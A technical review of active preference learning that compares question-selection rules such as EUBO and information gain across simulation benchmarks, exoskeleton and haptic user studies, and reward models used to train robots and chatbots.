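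The damage is not always large. Erarslan and colleagues varied their assumed noise from a quarter to four times its default value and found similar performance on seven test functions. However, the answers came from simulated people whose noise did not change during a session.

People get tired as they answer questions. If this raises σ but the learner's model holds σ constant, the learner will give too much weight to the least reliable answers, which come when near ties are already common. Asking for confidence ratings, as in the vibration study, can help the learner give these answers less weight afterwards. The learner can also stop sooner. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no question has a positive score.

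They prove that this stopping rule is optimal among sequences of questions fixed in advance, but a learner that can react to answers may do better by continuing. For the earlier learner that is 99% sure a person prefers strong vibrations, the next question provides an expected 0.016 bits. If the answer is a surprise, a second question provides an expected 0.076 bits. With a penalty of 0.02 bits per question, a learner following the rule stops immediately. Asking one question, and a second only after a surprise, would gain about 0.005 bits on average after subtracting the penalties.

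EUBO has the opposite problem. A learner that stops when EUBO's predicted gain no longer justifies the person's time would keep asking questions that barely improve the recommendation, because EUBO overestimates the gain from comparing near ties. When √v = 0.1σ, its prediction is ten times too high. The exact knowledge gradient would give a more realistic estimate, though it also measures only the gain from the next question.

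Changes in taste and effects of presentation order are harder to handle because they don't average out as random errors do. Suppose a person favours whichever option they experienced last, as if its utility were 0.3σ higher. In an exact tie they will pick it 62% of the time, and more answers will only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. Randomising the order helps when the learner can present either option first. This is impossible in the food-production method because the new sample always comes second. Erarslan and colleagues note that their model leaves out order and carry-over effects.

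Old answers also become misleading when the person's taste drifts. A learner that assumes a fixed f treats early and late answers as equally relevant, so neither EUBO nor information gain gives it a reason to repeat an early question just to check whether the person has changed their mind.

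## How quickly each rule finds a good option

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of EUBO and information gain, using simulated people. They studied designs that each produce several outcomes, such as a car's mass and several measures of how well it protects people in a crash. Measuring these outcomes takes a slow experiment or simulation, so the learner can measure only a few dozen designs. A person can compare outcomes in seconds, and can say whether they would prefer a light car with moderate protection or a heavier one with better protection even if nobody has designed either.

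Lin and colleagues call this stage preference exploration. The learner uses one Gaussian process to predict a design's outcomes from its settings and another, the preference model, to estimate how much the person values any combination of outcomes. In each question, the person therefore compares two combinations of outcomes, while the final recommendation is a design.

### EUBO against BALD

The person can compare imaginary outcomes, so the learner has to choose which ones to consider. Lin and colleagues tried two search regions. The first is a wide box in which each outcome can take any value in its range, regardless of the others. The second contains only outcomes that some design could plausibly produce. To search this second region, the learner draws one possible outcome function from its model before each question, computes the outcomes it implies for every design, and scores pairs of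 them. As the learner measures more designs, the draws become more alike, so the region changes less between questions.

The main tests used four problems.

| Problem | Settings | Outcomes | What the simulated person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | 5 | 3 | Good results on every outcome at once |
| DTLZ2, a standard test function | 8 | 4 | Outcomes close to a target |
| OSY, a standard test function | 6 | 8 | More of each outcome, with diminishing returns |
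| Car cab design | 7 | 9 | More of each outcome, with diminishing returns |

The learner first measured 16 designs for vehicle safety and 32 for each of the other problems. It asked for two random comparisons per outcome, then let the acquisition rule choose the rest. After every five comparisons, Lin and colleagues recorded the true utility of the design the learner would recommend. They repeated each test 100 times. The simulated people picked the worse option 10% of the time, an error rate Lin and colleagues had seen in pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta.

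EUBO over plausible outcomes did at least as well as the alternatives throughout the session on all four problems. So did EUBO-ζ, a variant that draws the plausible outcomes in a simpler way. BALD over the same outcomes was competitive but slightly worse. Lin and colleagues plot the results with error bars of two standard errors but don't tabulate the differences, so it is hard to state the gap more precisely. They also call BALD over plausible outcomes "a strong and fast baseline" and suggest that new rules based on information could do well.

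Lin and colleagues found a much larger gap in one of four further tests, where both versions of EUBO did far better than the other methods. The test used OSY again, but with a simulated person whose utility falls almost to zero if a design breaks any of six constraints. Many designs break at least one. Lin and colleagues suggest that comparing two such designs may help the learner to map the person's utility function, but does little to find the best design. Theory predicts this difference. It may be small on most problems because, when utility varies smoothly, answers about mediocre options also give information about good ones.

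### Where the learner looks

The search region mattered as well as the rule. When EUBO searched the wide box, too many of its questions were about outcomes that no design could achieve, and its preference model became progressively worse at identifying the best design.

For example, suppose each outcome runs from 0 to 1 and more is always better, but the outcomes of any real design add up to at most 1. Once the learner has learned that more is better, EUBO over the box favours pairs near the corner where every outcome equals 1. The person can say which of two impossible designs they prefer, but the answer may reveal little about the trade-offs that real designs involve. This waste grows quickly with the number of outcomes, because the achievable share of the box falls from half with two outcomes to one part in 362,880 with nine.

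EUBO's theoretical guarantee also doesn't hold in the box, because the learner can't recommend the option the person picks if no design can produce it.

The box in these tests somewhat favored the methods that used it. Lin and colleagues set its limits from 100 million simulated designs and added a margin. A real user would have to guess the limits, and could easily make the box much larger or leave out the best designs.

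In later runs, the learner alternated between questions and experiments. In each of three rounds, it asked for 25 comparisons and then measured a new batch of 8 or 16 designs. The score was the true utility of the best design measured so far, averaged over 30 runs. EUBO over plausible outcomes and EUBO-ζ consistently outscored every method except a search that already knew the person's utility function. As before, methods that searched the box tended to do worse. Asking for all 75 comparisons before the later experiments made little difference to EUBO.

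The region from which a rule draws its questions can also be too small. Wang and colleagues compared a version of EUBO that could propose any outcomes with one limited to outcomes already measured. Both used a Gaussian process and faced the same noise, and the unrestricted version did better. When the learner has measured only a few designs, there may be none close to what the person wants.

*Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) found a similar problem with shortlists. Its learner can compute a design's outcomes with little computation, so it can check which outcomes are achievable. One version searches all designs as it asks questions. Another first builds a shortlist that approximates the Pareto front, the set of designs for which no alternative is better on one outcome without being worse on another,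 and then asks only about designs on that shortlist. Each version asked 50 questions after a random start, on four problems with three to nine outcomes.

Searching all designs worked better than using the shortlist on every problem except the one with three outcomes. The shortlist often helped the learner progress faster at first, because it had already removed the bad designs, but progress then stalled. A fixed list may contain nothing very close to the person's favourite, especially when there are many outcomes to trade off. All of Huber and colleagues' versions used EUBO, so their results don't test information gain, but they show that two learners with the same rule can progress at very different speeds.

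### Mistakes that depend on the question

In the main tests by Lin and colleagues, simulated people chose the better option 90% of the time, even when the two options were almost equally good. This favoured EUBO by hiding its tendency to overvalue near ties.

Lin and colleagues therefore ran the four main problems again with probit noise, which makes mistakes more likely when the utilities are close. They set the noise so that the simulated people erred 10% of the time on average when comparing designs from the top tenth. EUBO over plausible outcomes and EUBO-ζ still did at least as well as BALD. The table shows how often the simulated people picked the worse option under each rule.

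| Problem | BALD | EUBO | EUBO-ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | 12.8% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| DTLZ2 | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| OSY | 11.3% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| Car cab design | 12.1% | 8.5% | 17.9% |

EUBO's questions produced more mistakes than BALD's on two of the four problems, and EUBO-ζ's did on three, which suggests that EUBO does not always drift towards near ties. On OSY, one in five answers to EUBO-ζ's questions was wrong, yet EUBO-ζ still did at least as well as BALD. Near ties probably wasted some questions, but not enough to cancel EUBO's advantage within 75 comparisons.

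Part of BALD's small deficit may also come from its implementation. The published pseudo-code for its score sets the noise scale to 1, whereas the preference model has its own noise parameter. If the two values differed, the score would have misestimated the information to be gained from near ties.

### EUBO against other rules for finding the best option

Astudillo and colleagues ran a longer test in which people compare the options directly, with no outcomes in between. Three of the six problems were standard test functions with six or seven settings. The other three drew on more realistic data:

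- Car cab design, with its seven settings.
- Sushi, based on real people's preferences among 100 kinds.
- Animation, in which people had compared 100 random pairs of particle effects and said which looked more like fire. Astudillo and colleagues fitted a model to these answers and used it as the simulated person.

Each run began with 16 to 28 random comparisons, followed by 150 that the rule chose. Astudillo and colleagues averaged the results over 50 or 100 runs. EUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except car cab design. Expected improvement came closest to it overall, followed by Thompson sampling, which draws two utility functions from the learner's beliefs and compares the best option under one with the best under the other.

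EUBO also beat MPES, the rule based on information gain about which option is best. This is useful evidence about how to search for a single good option, but it doesn't test information gain about the whole utility function, because Astudillo and colleagues did not include BALD. MPES already concentrates on promising options. It may have done worse because it doesn't account for how much better one option is than another, or because of errors in the difficult approximation it needs, a possibility Astudillo and colleagues mention.

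On three of the problems, they varied the noise so that simulated people erred in 10%, 20% or 30% of comparisons among the top 1% of options. EUBO stayed ahead at every level, and its lead was largest at 10%, which is consistent with the theory. In later tests by Wu and Gardner, the exact knowledge gradient usually beat EUBO, which suggests that EUBO could still be improved on.

Every rule that Astudillo and colleagues tested needed fewer questions to reach a given regret when each question offered four options instead of two, and EUBO seemed to benefit most. Going from four options to six helped much less. Each best-of-four answer gives three pairwise comparisons, because the chosen option beats three others. But choosing the best of four takes a person longer than choosing between two, so the saving in time may be small.

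### Computing time

A rule that needs fewer questions can still be slower if the person has to wait for each question. Astudillo and colleagues report how many seconds each rule took, on average, to choose a pair.

| Problem | EUBO | MPES | Expected improvement | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 12.4 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Alpine1 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Hartmann | 8.3 | 15.3 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
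| Animation | 8.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Car cab design | 7.2 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Sushi | 7.5 | 23.9 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

MPES took between 1.5 and 3.2 times as long as EUBO, because it has to approximate an average over all the places where the best option might be. Over 150 questions, the average wait would total about 23 minutes for EUBO and 44 minutes for MPES.

In the pilot studies that Lin and colleagues describe, people took 8 to 13 seconds per comparison on average. If the learner used that time to prepare for both possible answers in parallel, EUBO's computation would roughly fit, but MPES's usually would not.

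Computing time gives little reason to prefer EUBO to BALD, since both scores can be computed quickly for a pair. The choice of preference model can affect computing time more than the choice of rule. *DT-PBO* (Leenders et al., 2025) replaced the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which sorts options into groups using simple tests on their settings and gives every option in a group the same utility. This method ran 10 to 400 times faster than methods based on Gaussian processes.

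### Newer tests

Recent work has mostly adopted EUBO without testing it against information gain. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people comment in ordinary language and a language model turns their comments into pairwise answers. One comment, such as that accuracy matters more than training time, can settle many comparisons. To reduce labelling costs, the learner can use EUBO to choose which pairs the language model judges. The paper compares this with choosing pairs at random.

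Leenders and colleagues tested EUBO with both their decision tree and an ordinary Gaussian process on eight functions with two to six settings. Each run had 200 error-free comparisons after a random start. The tree found better options on three functions, most of which had many local peaks. It did worse on two smooth ones, where a Gaussian process can generalise well from a few answers. Both models used the same rule, so a benchmark that pairs each rule with one model may partly measure how well the model suits the problem.

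They also tried the method on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With either model, EUBO found the person's favourite in fewer than nine questions about 70% of the time. A learner with no model can find the best of ten in nine questions by comparing the winner so far with each new option in turn. So EUBO usually saved some questions on this small problem, but in the other 30% of cases it had no advantage over this model-free approach.

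A tree gives all options in the same group the same estimated utility, so comparing two of them has no benefit under EUBO, even if the group is too coarse and one option is much better. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for questions that are likely to change how the tree divides the options. The complete method was better at finding the person's favourite design than two existing methods, although its final set of designs was slightly worse on average. The existing methods used different preference models as well as different questions, so the tests don't show how much the bonus contributed.

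Changing the kind of question may help more than changing the rule. In *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025) study people who must balance a model's accuracy against the privacy of its training data. They show each person a curve of possible trade-offs and ask them to pick a point on it, instead of asking them to choose between two combinations. Each answer therefore reveals a preference over a whole range of options. On six real datasets, this method needed significantly fewer interactions than the methods it was compared with, though it also benefited from prior knowledge of the true curve's shape.

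### What simulated people leave out

Simulated people find every comparison equally easy to read, but real people may not be able to weigh many outcomes at once. Quadt and colleagues limit their tests to five outcomes because, they say, people cannot make valid overall comparisons of more. Two of the four main problems in Lin and colleagues' comparison have eight or nine outcomes. The pilot studies are somewhat reassuring because participants compared up to nine outcomes with an overall error rate of about 10%. But these participants tuned such systems as part of their job, and a newcomer might look at only one or two outcomes and ignore the rest, which neither rule's model allows for.

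Simulation results can also make unnoticeable differences look large. Astudillo and colleagues plot regret on a logarithmic scale, where a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 looks as large as a fall from 1 to 0.1. The person may notice only the larger improvement. EUBO's lead over expected improvement grows late in the session, when regret is already low, so some of that lead may have no practical value.

The simulated tastes are usually simple formulas. Quadt and colleagues included a more realistic utility function, based on psychological studies, in which some simulated people readily accept trade-offs and others strongly dislike any result below a threshold. But even these simulated people know exactly what they want before the first question, while real people often discover their preferences as they see what is possible. The choice of questions could affect what real people discover, and simulations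 with fixed utility functions leave this effect out. EUBO shows people good options early, which might help them form realistic expectations. Information gain may show them a wider range, which might reveal a kind of option they had not considered.

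## When an accurate model of all preferences is worth having

The simulations in which EUBO beat BALD scored a single recommendation from a fixed set of options. In practice, the set may change after the questions end. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for using information gain in their vibration study. A car maker may cap the strength of its vibrations for safety. It may also need separate vibrations for lane warnings, collision warnings and navigation that drivers can tell apart. With an accurate model of how much the person values every vibration, the learner can find the best ones within the new limits without asking more questions.

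### If the best options disappear

The earlier example with four options shows how likely such a change must be before it affects which question to ask. A and B look good, while C and D look poor but are less familiar. Suppose that after the person answers one question, there is a probability p that A and B both become unavailable. The learner then recommends the best remaining option.

If A and B disappear, the learner must recommend C or D. If it has not asked which is better, either one has an expected utility of −1. If it has asked, it recommends the winner, which has an expected utility of −0.23, so the question is worth 0.77. If A and B stay, the answer about C and D does not change the recommendation. The question about A and B is worth 0.074 if they stay and nothing if they disappear. If A and B disappear with probability p, the expected value of asking about C and D is 0.77p, and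 that of asking about A and B is 0.074(1 − p).

| Chance that A and B disappear | Value of asking about A and B | Value of asking about C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| 10% | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.383 |

The values are equal when p is about 8.8%. The best of the six possible questions compares A and B when p is lower and C and D when p is higher.

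Neither rule's formula contains p, so EUBO always selects the question about A and B, and information gain always selects the one about C and D. When p is 1%, information gain's question is worth about a tenth as much as the better one, and the same is true of EUBO's question when p is 50%. A learner that can estimate p should average each question's value over the two cases, much as Iqbal and Rainforth average over possible decision makers.

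The calculation also assumes that the learner can't ask again later. If the person is still available when A and B disappear, the question about C and D can wait until then. The calculation also covers only one question, whereas a real session may have 40. A single answer about C and D provides about 90% of the benefit of knowing exactly which is better (0.77 out of 0.85), so preparing for the loss of A and B takes up little of a 40-question session.

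The most important assumption is that A and B disappear together. If each of the four options disappears independently with probability p, the question about C and D helps only when A and B both disappear and C and D both remain available. The break-even point then rises to about 31%.

*The Unavailable Candidate Model* (Lu and Boutilier, 2010) explains why a group that needs only one winner might still want a full ranking. In the model, each candidate may become unavailable, independently of the others. For example, some of the people a hiring committee has interviewed may accept other jobs before they get an offer. If the committee has ranked them all, it can offer the job to the highest-ranked candidate who is still available, no matter which others have dropped out.

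Under this assumption, however, only the top of the ranking matters much. If each candidate has a 20% chance of dropping out, the committee will appoint one of its top three more than 99% of the time. Mistakes about the order of the tenth and eleventh candidates would almost never change who is appointed. With 10,000 vibrations, one similar to the favourite would almost certainly remain.

A model of all preferences is more valuable when one change rules out a whole region of options. Suppose a person's favourite vibrations are all near full strength, and a new safety rule caps strength at 60%. The rule excludes the favourites and everything similar to them. A learner that used EUBO may have asked about gentler vibrations only in its first few questions.

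### Reuse in a new situation

A new limit changes which options are available but not how much the person values them, while a new context can change the values too. Someone who likes a strong pulse for an explosion in a game may hate it for a text message, so an accurate model of their preferences in one context may be a poor guide to another. Zhang and colleagues say that information gain supports reuse across contexts, but their model leaves out the person's task, the person's grip and the meaning of the vibration.

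One remedy is to include the context in the question. In Giordani and colleagues' design for comparing Parkinson's treatments, clinicians judge outcomes for a patient of a given age group, sex and disease duration. Tolerance for a side effect can change with age, and the model can learn this. But it then has to learn more from the same number of questions.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) used simulated people to test what kind of accuracy carries over to new situations. In their main example, a self-driving car shares a road with another car. The person's preferences are represented by four weights, on the car's heading, lane keeping, speed and distance from the other car. A learner's accuracy can be measured by how close its estimated weights are to the true ones, or by how good the resulting driving is according to the true weights.

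For each of 40 simulated people, Wilde and colleagues generated 200 estimates of the weights. They then moved the other car's starting position to create five new situations. Driving quality in the new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with driving quality in the original one, but only 0.28 with the accuracy of the weights. With added features, such as acceleration, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

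Reuse therefore doesn't always require an accurate model of all preferences. Very different weights can lead to the same driving, so many errors in the weights don't affect it. But the new driving situations were close to the old one, with the same features and a slightly different start. Wilde and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a building in which people had marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. When the robot's start and goal changed, neither kind of accuracy predicted how well it would do. Its new route could pass through areas that had not mattered before, so learning about one route gave too little information about another.

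The same paper compares information gain about the weights with a second rule, different from EUBO, which pairs behaviours that are each ideal under some plausible set of weights. This rule favours pairs in which choosing the wrong behaviour would give a much worse result. After ten questions about the car with four weights, information gain had estimated the weights more accurately, but the two rules produced equally good driving. With more features, and for the robot, the second rule produced better behaviour.

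### The vibration study

Zhang and colleagues used information gain to choose every question for their 13 participants. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the rating set the noise scale for that answer, from 9 for "very unsure" to 0.01 for "very sure". For a utility difference of 1, the model assigned a very unsure person only a 54% chance of picking the better vibration, and a very sure person a chance of almost 100%.

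The learner then took the vibration with the highest estimated utility and six others from across the range, and used them to set four test questions:

- The best against the worst.
- The best against a middling one.
- Two vibrations with very different settings and very different estimated utilities.
- The best against the same middling one again, with their positions swapped.

The model correctly predicted 48 of 52 answers (92.3%). Participants also tuned their own favourites by hand. On average, the model ranked a person's top hand-tuned vibration above 81.2% of all possible vibrations. People rated their satisfaction with the recommended vibration at 6.5 out of 7 and their workload at 3.7 out of 20.

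These results show that the method is practical and that people liked the outcome, but they are much weaker evidence that it learned all of a person's preferences. Three of the four test questions compare the recommended vibration with another, so they mainly test the recommendation. None compares two vibrations that the model rates about equally, so even a crude model could do well. There are also only 52 answers, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 97% if they were independent. They are not, because each person gave four answers and one question was a repeat.

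The model does less well on the hand-tuned favourites, which are a harder test. A random vibration would rank above 50% of the others on average, so 81.2% is clearly better than guessing. But if each setting had ten levels, the model would rate nearly 1,900 of the 10,000 vibrations above the person's own favourite. The model may be inaccurate near the top, or people may be bad at tuning vibrations by hand. Zhang and colleagues do not report a direct comparison between the recommended vibration and the hand-tuned one, which would have helped to separate these explanations. They describe the learned model as a low-resolution approximation and note that people may not be able to tell similar vibrations apart.

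They also compared where the two rules' questions fell on a simulated landscape with several peaks. EUBO's questions clustered around one high peak, while those chosen by information gain were spread out. From this they argue that EUBO suits short sessions with a single goal and that information gain suits cases where the model will be reused, and they suggest using one after the other.

The argument is reasonable, but the comparison only illustrates it. Zhang and colleagues do not report how good either rule's recommendation or overall model was on that landscape, and no participant answered questions chosen by EUBO. A proper test would use each rule to question some people, then impose a limit such as a lower maximum strength. If the argument is right, EUBO should lead to better recommendations than information gain before the limit, and worse ones after it.

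### Finding the best gait or mapping them all

Exoskeleton research allows a closer look at the two goals, because teams with some of the same members pursued both with people wearing the same device, the Atalante. It moves the wearer's legs, and its gait depends on settings such as the length and duration of each step. Trying a gait takes much more effort than feeling a vibration, so a session includes only a few dozen gaits.

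Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, looked only for the best gait. In simulation, their learner found a sharp peak without learning what they call a "globally-accurate utility landscape". In their first experiment, three people each tried 20 gaits that differed only in step length. Each person then ranked the gaits the model rated highest, average and lowest, without being told which was which, and all three rankings matched the model's. A learner that looks only for the best option can therefore pass a test much like the one in the vibration study.

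Two later studies had different goals. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, again looked for the best gait. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, instead set out to map a person's preferences across all tolerable gaits, and accepted less detail near the best one.

| | Tucker and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
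|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 3 |
| Gait settings | 6 | 4 |
| Gaits tried while learning | 30 | 30 |
| Rule | Thompson sampling | Information gain among tolerable gaits |
| Final test | Recommended gait against four random ones | Category labels for ten new gaits |
| Result | The person preferred the recommended gait in 20 of 24 comparisons | Most predicted labels were within one category of the person's |

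In both studies, people compared each gait with the previous one. Tucker and colleagues also let them suggest changes, such as a longer step. Li and colleagues also asked people to label each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". Comparisons alone can't show which gaits are tolerable, but the labels let the learner estimate where the "very bad" gaits begin and stop selecting them.

The search for the best gait mostly worked, although one of the six people preferred the recommended gait in only one of four comparisons. The map is harder to judge because being within one category is a low standard. A model that always predicted "neutral" would meet it for every label except "very bad". Li and colleagues also did not test their model's highest-rated gait against random ones, so it is unknown how much the wider search reduced the quality of the recommendation.

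The map showed that all three people strongly disliked gaits with the least sideways or forward tilt of the pelvis, but disagreed about step length and duration. Li and colleagues argue that a search for the best gait could not show this, because most of its data come from near the best one. That is true of the search itself, but a few extra comparisons can supply some of the missing information. Tucker and colleagues used their final comparisons with random gaits to study what people liked. A measure of static stability predicted all of one person's choices, and a measure of dynamic stability predicted all the choices of two others.

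In the mapping study, the two people with exoskeleton experience seemed to care most about step duration and sideways tilt, while the newcomer seemed to care most about forward tilt. Three people are far too few to establish a pattern. But if experience does change what people like, a map of someone's preferences from their first session may soon be out of date.

The team later combined both approaches in a software toolbox, described in *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022). In simulations, searching for the best option led to more trials of good options, while using information gain spread the questions more evenly and avoided the worst options, as Zhang and colleagues also found. But the team measured the two approaches on different test functions, scoring the first by its recommendation and the second by its predicted labels, so the simulations don't show how much recommendation quality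 a person gives up for a more accurate model of all their preferences, or the reverse.

### Accuracy where it will be useful

The main objection to learning all of a person's preferences is that much of the accuracy will be wasted. Nobody needs to know, for example, which of two painful gaits is worse. Someone who favours information gain can reply that the learner only needs to learn preferences over the options people might use.

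Li and colleagues' learner considers only gaits that it predicts are tolerable. In simulations, a strict version predicted comparisons among tolerable gaits about as well as an unrestricted learner, and predicted their labels slightly better. It also tried fewer intolerable gaits.

The restriction can also make the rules agree. In the four-option example, the learner excludes C and D by considering only options with an expected utility above 0. Information gain then selects the question comparing A and B, as EUBO does.

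A restriction is only as reliable as the utility estimates it uses. The strict version requires a gait's estimated utility to clear the threshold by a margin that grows with the learner's uncertainty, so it can exclude a good gait just because nobody has tried anything similar. The learner might then never ask the question that would correct the mistake. With real people, Li and colleagues used a lenient version, which keeps uncertain gaits that might clear the threshold but also lets through a few more unpleasant ones.

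The user can specify a population instead of a region. Giordani and colleagues' targeted rule selects questions about the trade-offs that determine which drug is better for the patients a clinic expects to treat. Their simulations also measured the loss from wrong treatment decisions, counting a mistake as worse when one drug was clearly better. When the drugs differed mildly, the targeted rule's loss after 80 comparisons was about a quarter of BALD's and about a third of that under EPIG, which had the same target patients.

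This answers much of the objection, but it makes the model less reusable, and reuse was what justified a broad model. Giordani and colleagues warn that their model may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients. If few of those patients are over 80, the learner will tend to ask few questions about trade-offs that matter mainly at that age. A clinic for the very old that later adopted the model might have to question its clinicians again.

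## Reward models that train AI systems

A reward model scores an AI system's behaviour. Developers fit it to people's comparisons of options, such as a robot's movements or a chatbot's replies, and then train the system to score highly. The score stands in for the latent utility f. For chatbots, the usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model to their answers with the logistic formula. The model then scores far more replies than people could judge.

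### Why neither goal fits exactly

A chatbot has to answer many prompts, so its developers are not looking for a single best option. Even for one prompt, training usually leaves the system with a spread of replies, because developers penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original system

The KL divergence measures how far the system's probabilities have moved from their original values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each reply's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward.

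Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, worth 2, 1 and 0, which the original system gives equally often. With β = 1 and an accurate reward model, the trained system gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, for an average value of 1.58. If the reward model swaps the scores of the two worse replies, the average falls to 1.42, even though its simple regret is zero because it still identifies the best reply. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also use three replies to argue that a reward model must do more than identify the best one.

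Learning every preference equally well is also a poor goal for a reward model, because training pushes the system towards replies that score highly. Suppose a reward model orders 990 of 1,000 replies perfectly but puts the ten worst at the top. It still orders at least 98% of all pairs correctly, but if β is small, the trained system will give one of those ten replies almost every time.

Information gain doesn't depend on how good the options look, so it gives no particular priority to questions about these ten. EUBO does, because it favours options with high expected utility. But the first question it selects may compare two of the ten with each other, and the answer can't show that both are bad.

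Whichever rule they use, developers can reduce this problem by having people compare replies written by the partly trained system. As the system starts to favour replies that the reward model overrates, these appear in the questions, and people's answers can correct those replies' scores.

### Robots and information about behaviour

Information gain became a standard rule in robotics partly because robots' reward models were small. Many are weighted sums of a few features, such as speed and distance from other cars, so a learner can easily draw hundreds of plausible sets of weights and compute the information gain from their predictions. People also find questions chosen by information gain easier to answer, as the user studies of simulated cars and robot arms showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as an advantage over volume removal.

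In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that learning about every weight is often wasteful, because many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. Information gain treats uncertainty about all weights as equally important, even though some matter only for a few unusual movements. It also ignores the setting where the robot will work if people answer questions about a different one.

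Their rule asks about behaviour instead. The designer first chooses a measure f(w, w′) of how well two reward functions, w and w′, agree about the behaviour that matters. The learner then looks for the question whose answer should leave it with reward functions that agree as much as possible:

Score(A, B) = Σ over answers y of E[P(y | w) P(y | w′) f(w, w′)] / P(y)

The average is over pairs of reward functions drawn from the learner's current beliefs, so the learner can score every question with one set of draws, without updating its beliefs for each possible answer.

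For example, suppose four reward functions are equally plausible. Functions 1 and 2 make the robot behave one way, and functions 3 and 4 another. The first of two error-free questions separates functions 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, and the second separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. Both have an information gain of one bit. Let f be 0 for two functions that lead to the same behaviour and −1 for two that don't. The first question then scores −½, which is no better than asking nothing, while the second scores 0, the highest possible value.

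Ellis and colleagues tried several versions of f. One measures how well each reward function predicts the other's choices on a set of target comparisons, which serves much the same purpose as EPIG. Another compares how the two functions rank a set of target behaviours. They tested the rule on three problems in which the reward model would be used somewhere new:

- Artificial robot movements with 15 features, 10 of which followed a different distribution in the new setting.
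- A robot arm that feeds a patient. The questions showed one make of arm, but a different make would use the reward model.
- Comments on Reddit. The learner asked about writing quality in a forum for veterinary questions, then had to judge comments in a philosophy forum.

The new rule beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%. Some of that advantage comes from giving the rule information about the new setting, which ordinary information gain does not use. Ellis and colleagues simulated the people and represented their views of writing quality as random weights on 11 features such as readability and sentiment, so the Reddit test provides little evidence about real readers. They measured how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones but did not train a robot on them.

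A rule designed for the final measure did not always score best on that measure. On the Reddit problem, the version designed to predict choices also did best on the ranking measure, ahead of the version designed for ranking. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method chooses questions one at a time.

### Extending information gain to neural networks

A neural network may have thousands of weights or many more, which makes it hard to sample plausible reward functions. The usual shortcut is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but this takes time. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this by letting the network's weights vary in only a few directions.

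1. The learner trains one network on a small set of initial answers and records how its weights change.
2. It finds the 200 directions that best describe those changes, and from then on adjusts the weights only along them.
3. It keeps a Gaussian belief about the 200 coordinates. After each answer it updates that belief with an extended Kalman filter, a method for tracking moving objects that replaces curves with straight-line approximations.
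4. It draws 100 plausible networks from the belief and uses their predictions to compute the information gain of each question.

A full Gaussian belief over a network's 5,000 weights would need a table of 25 million variances and covariances, while a belief over 200 coordinates needs only 40,000 entries. The filter also uses only the latest answer for each update, whereas the methods it was compared with had to reprocess all the earlier ones.

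Zhou and Biyik tested their method on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze, with 60 questions per task. On average, it predicted held-out choices at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative. They also compared information gain with two other acquisition rules, disagreement and predicted entropy. Only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five ways of representing uncertainty.

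However, the better predictions did not produce better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained simulated robots on the learned rewards, the robots performed about equally well under all the methods, and as well as or slightly worse than under the true reward. This agrees with the driving simulations, in which errors in the weights often had little effect on the driving. The method also assumes one person with one set of preferences. None of the methods predicted well when the answers came from a crowd, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether theirs would work for the very large reward models used with chatbots.

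The two studies support choosing questions by information gain rather than at random, and seeking information about behaviour rather than about weights. Neither included EUBO, so they don't show how a rule that favours good options would have performed.

### Double Thompson sampling

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with language models that included such a rule. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 replies to each prompt, and an acquisition rule picked two for a simulated person to compare. The simulated person was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The learner represented its uncertainty with ten small networks.

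The information-seeking rule, infomax, picked the pair for which the predicted probability of a choice varied most across the plausible reward functions. This score differs from information gain, but both are zero when all the plausible functions predict the same probability. Double Thompson sampling drew two reward functions at random and paired the best reply under each, drawing again if the two replies were the same.

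Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining the scores of replies that earlier answers had shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling did best overall. It used about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

Dwaracherla and colleagues measured performance by having Gemini Nano write 100 replies to each new prompt and keeping the one that the learned reward model scored highest. This was close to recommending a single option for each prompt, because only mistakes near the top of the ranking mattered. The test therefore suited a rule that looks for good replies.

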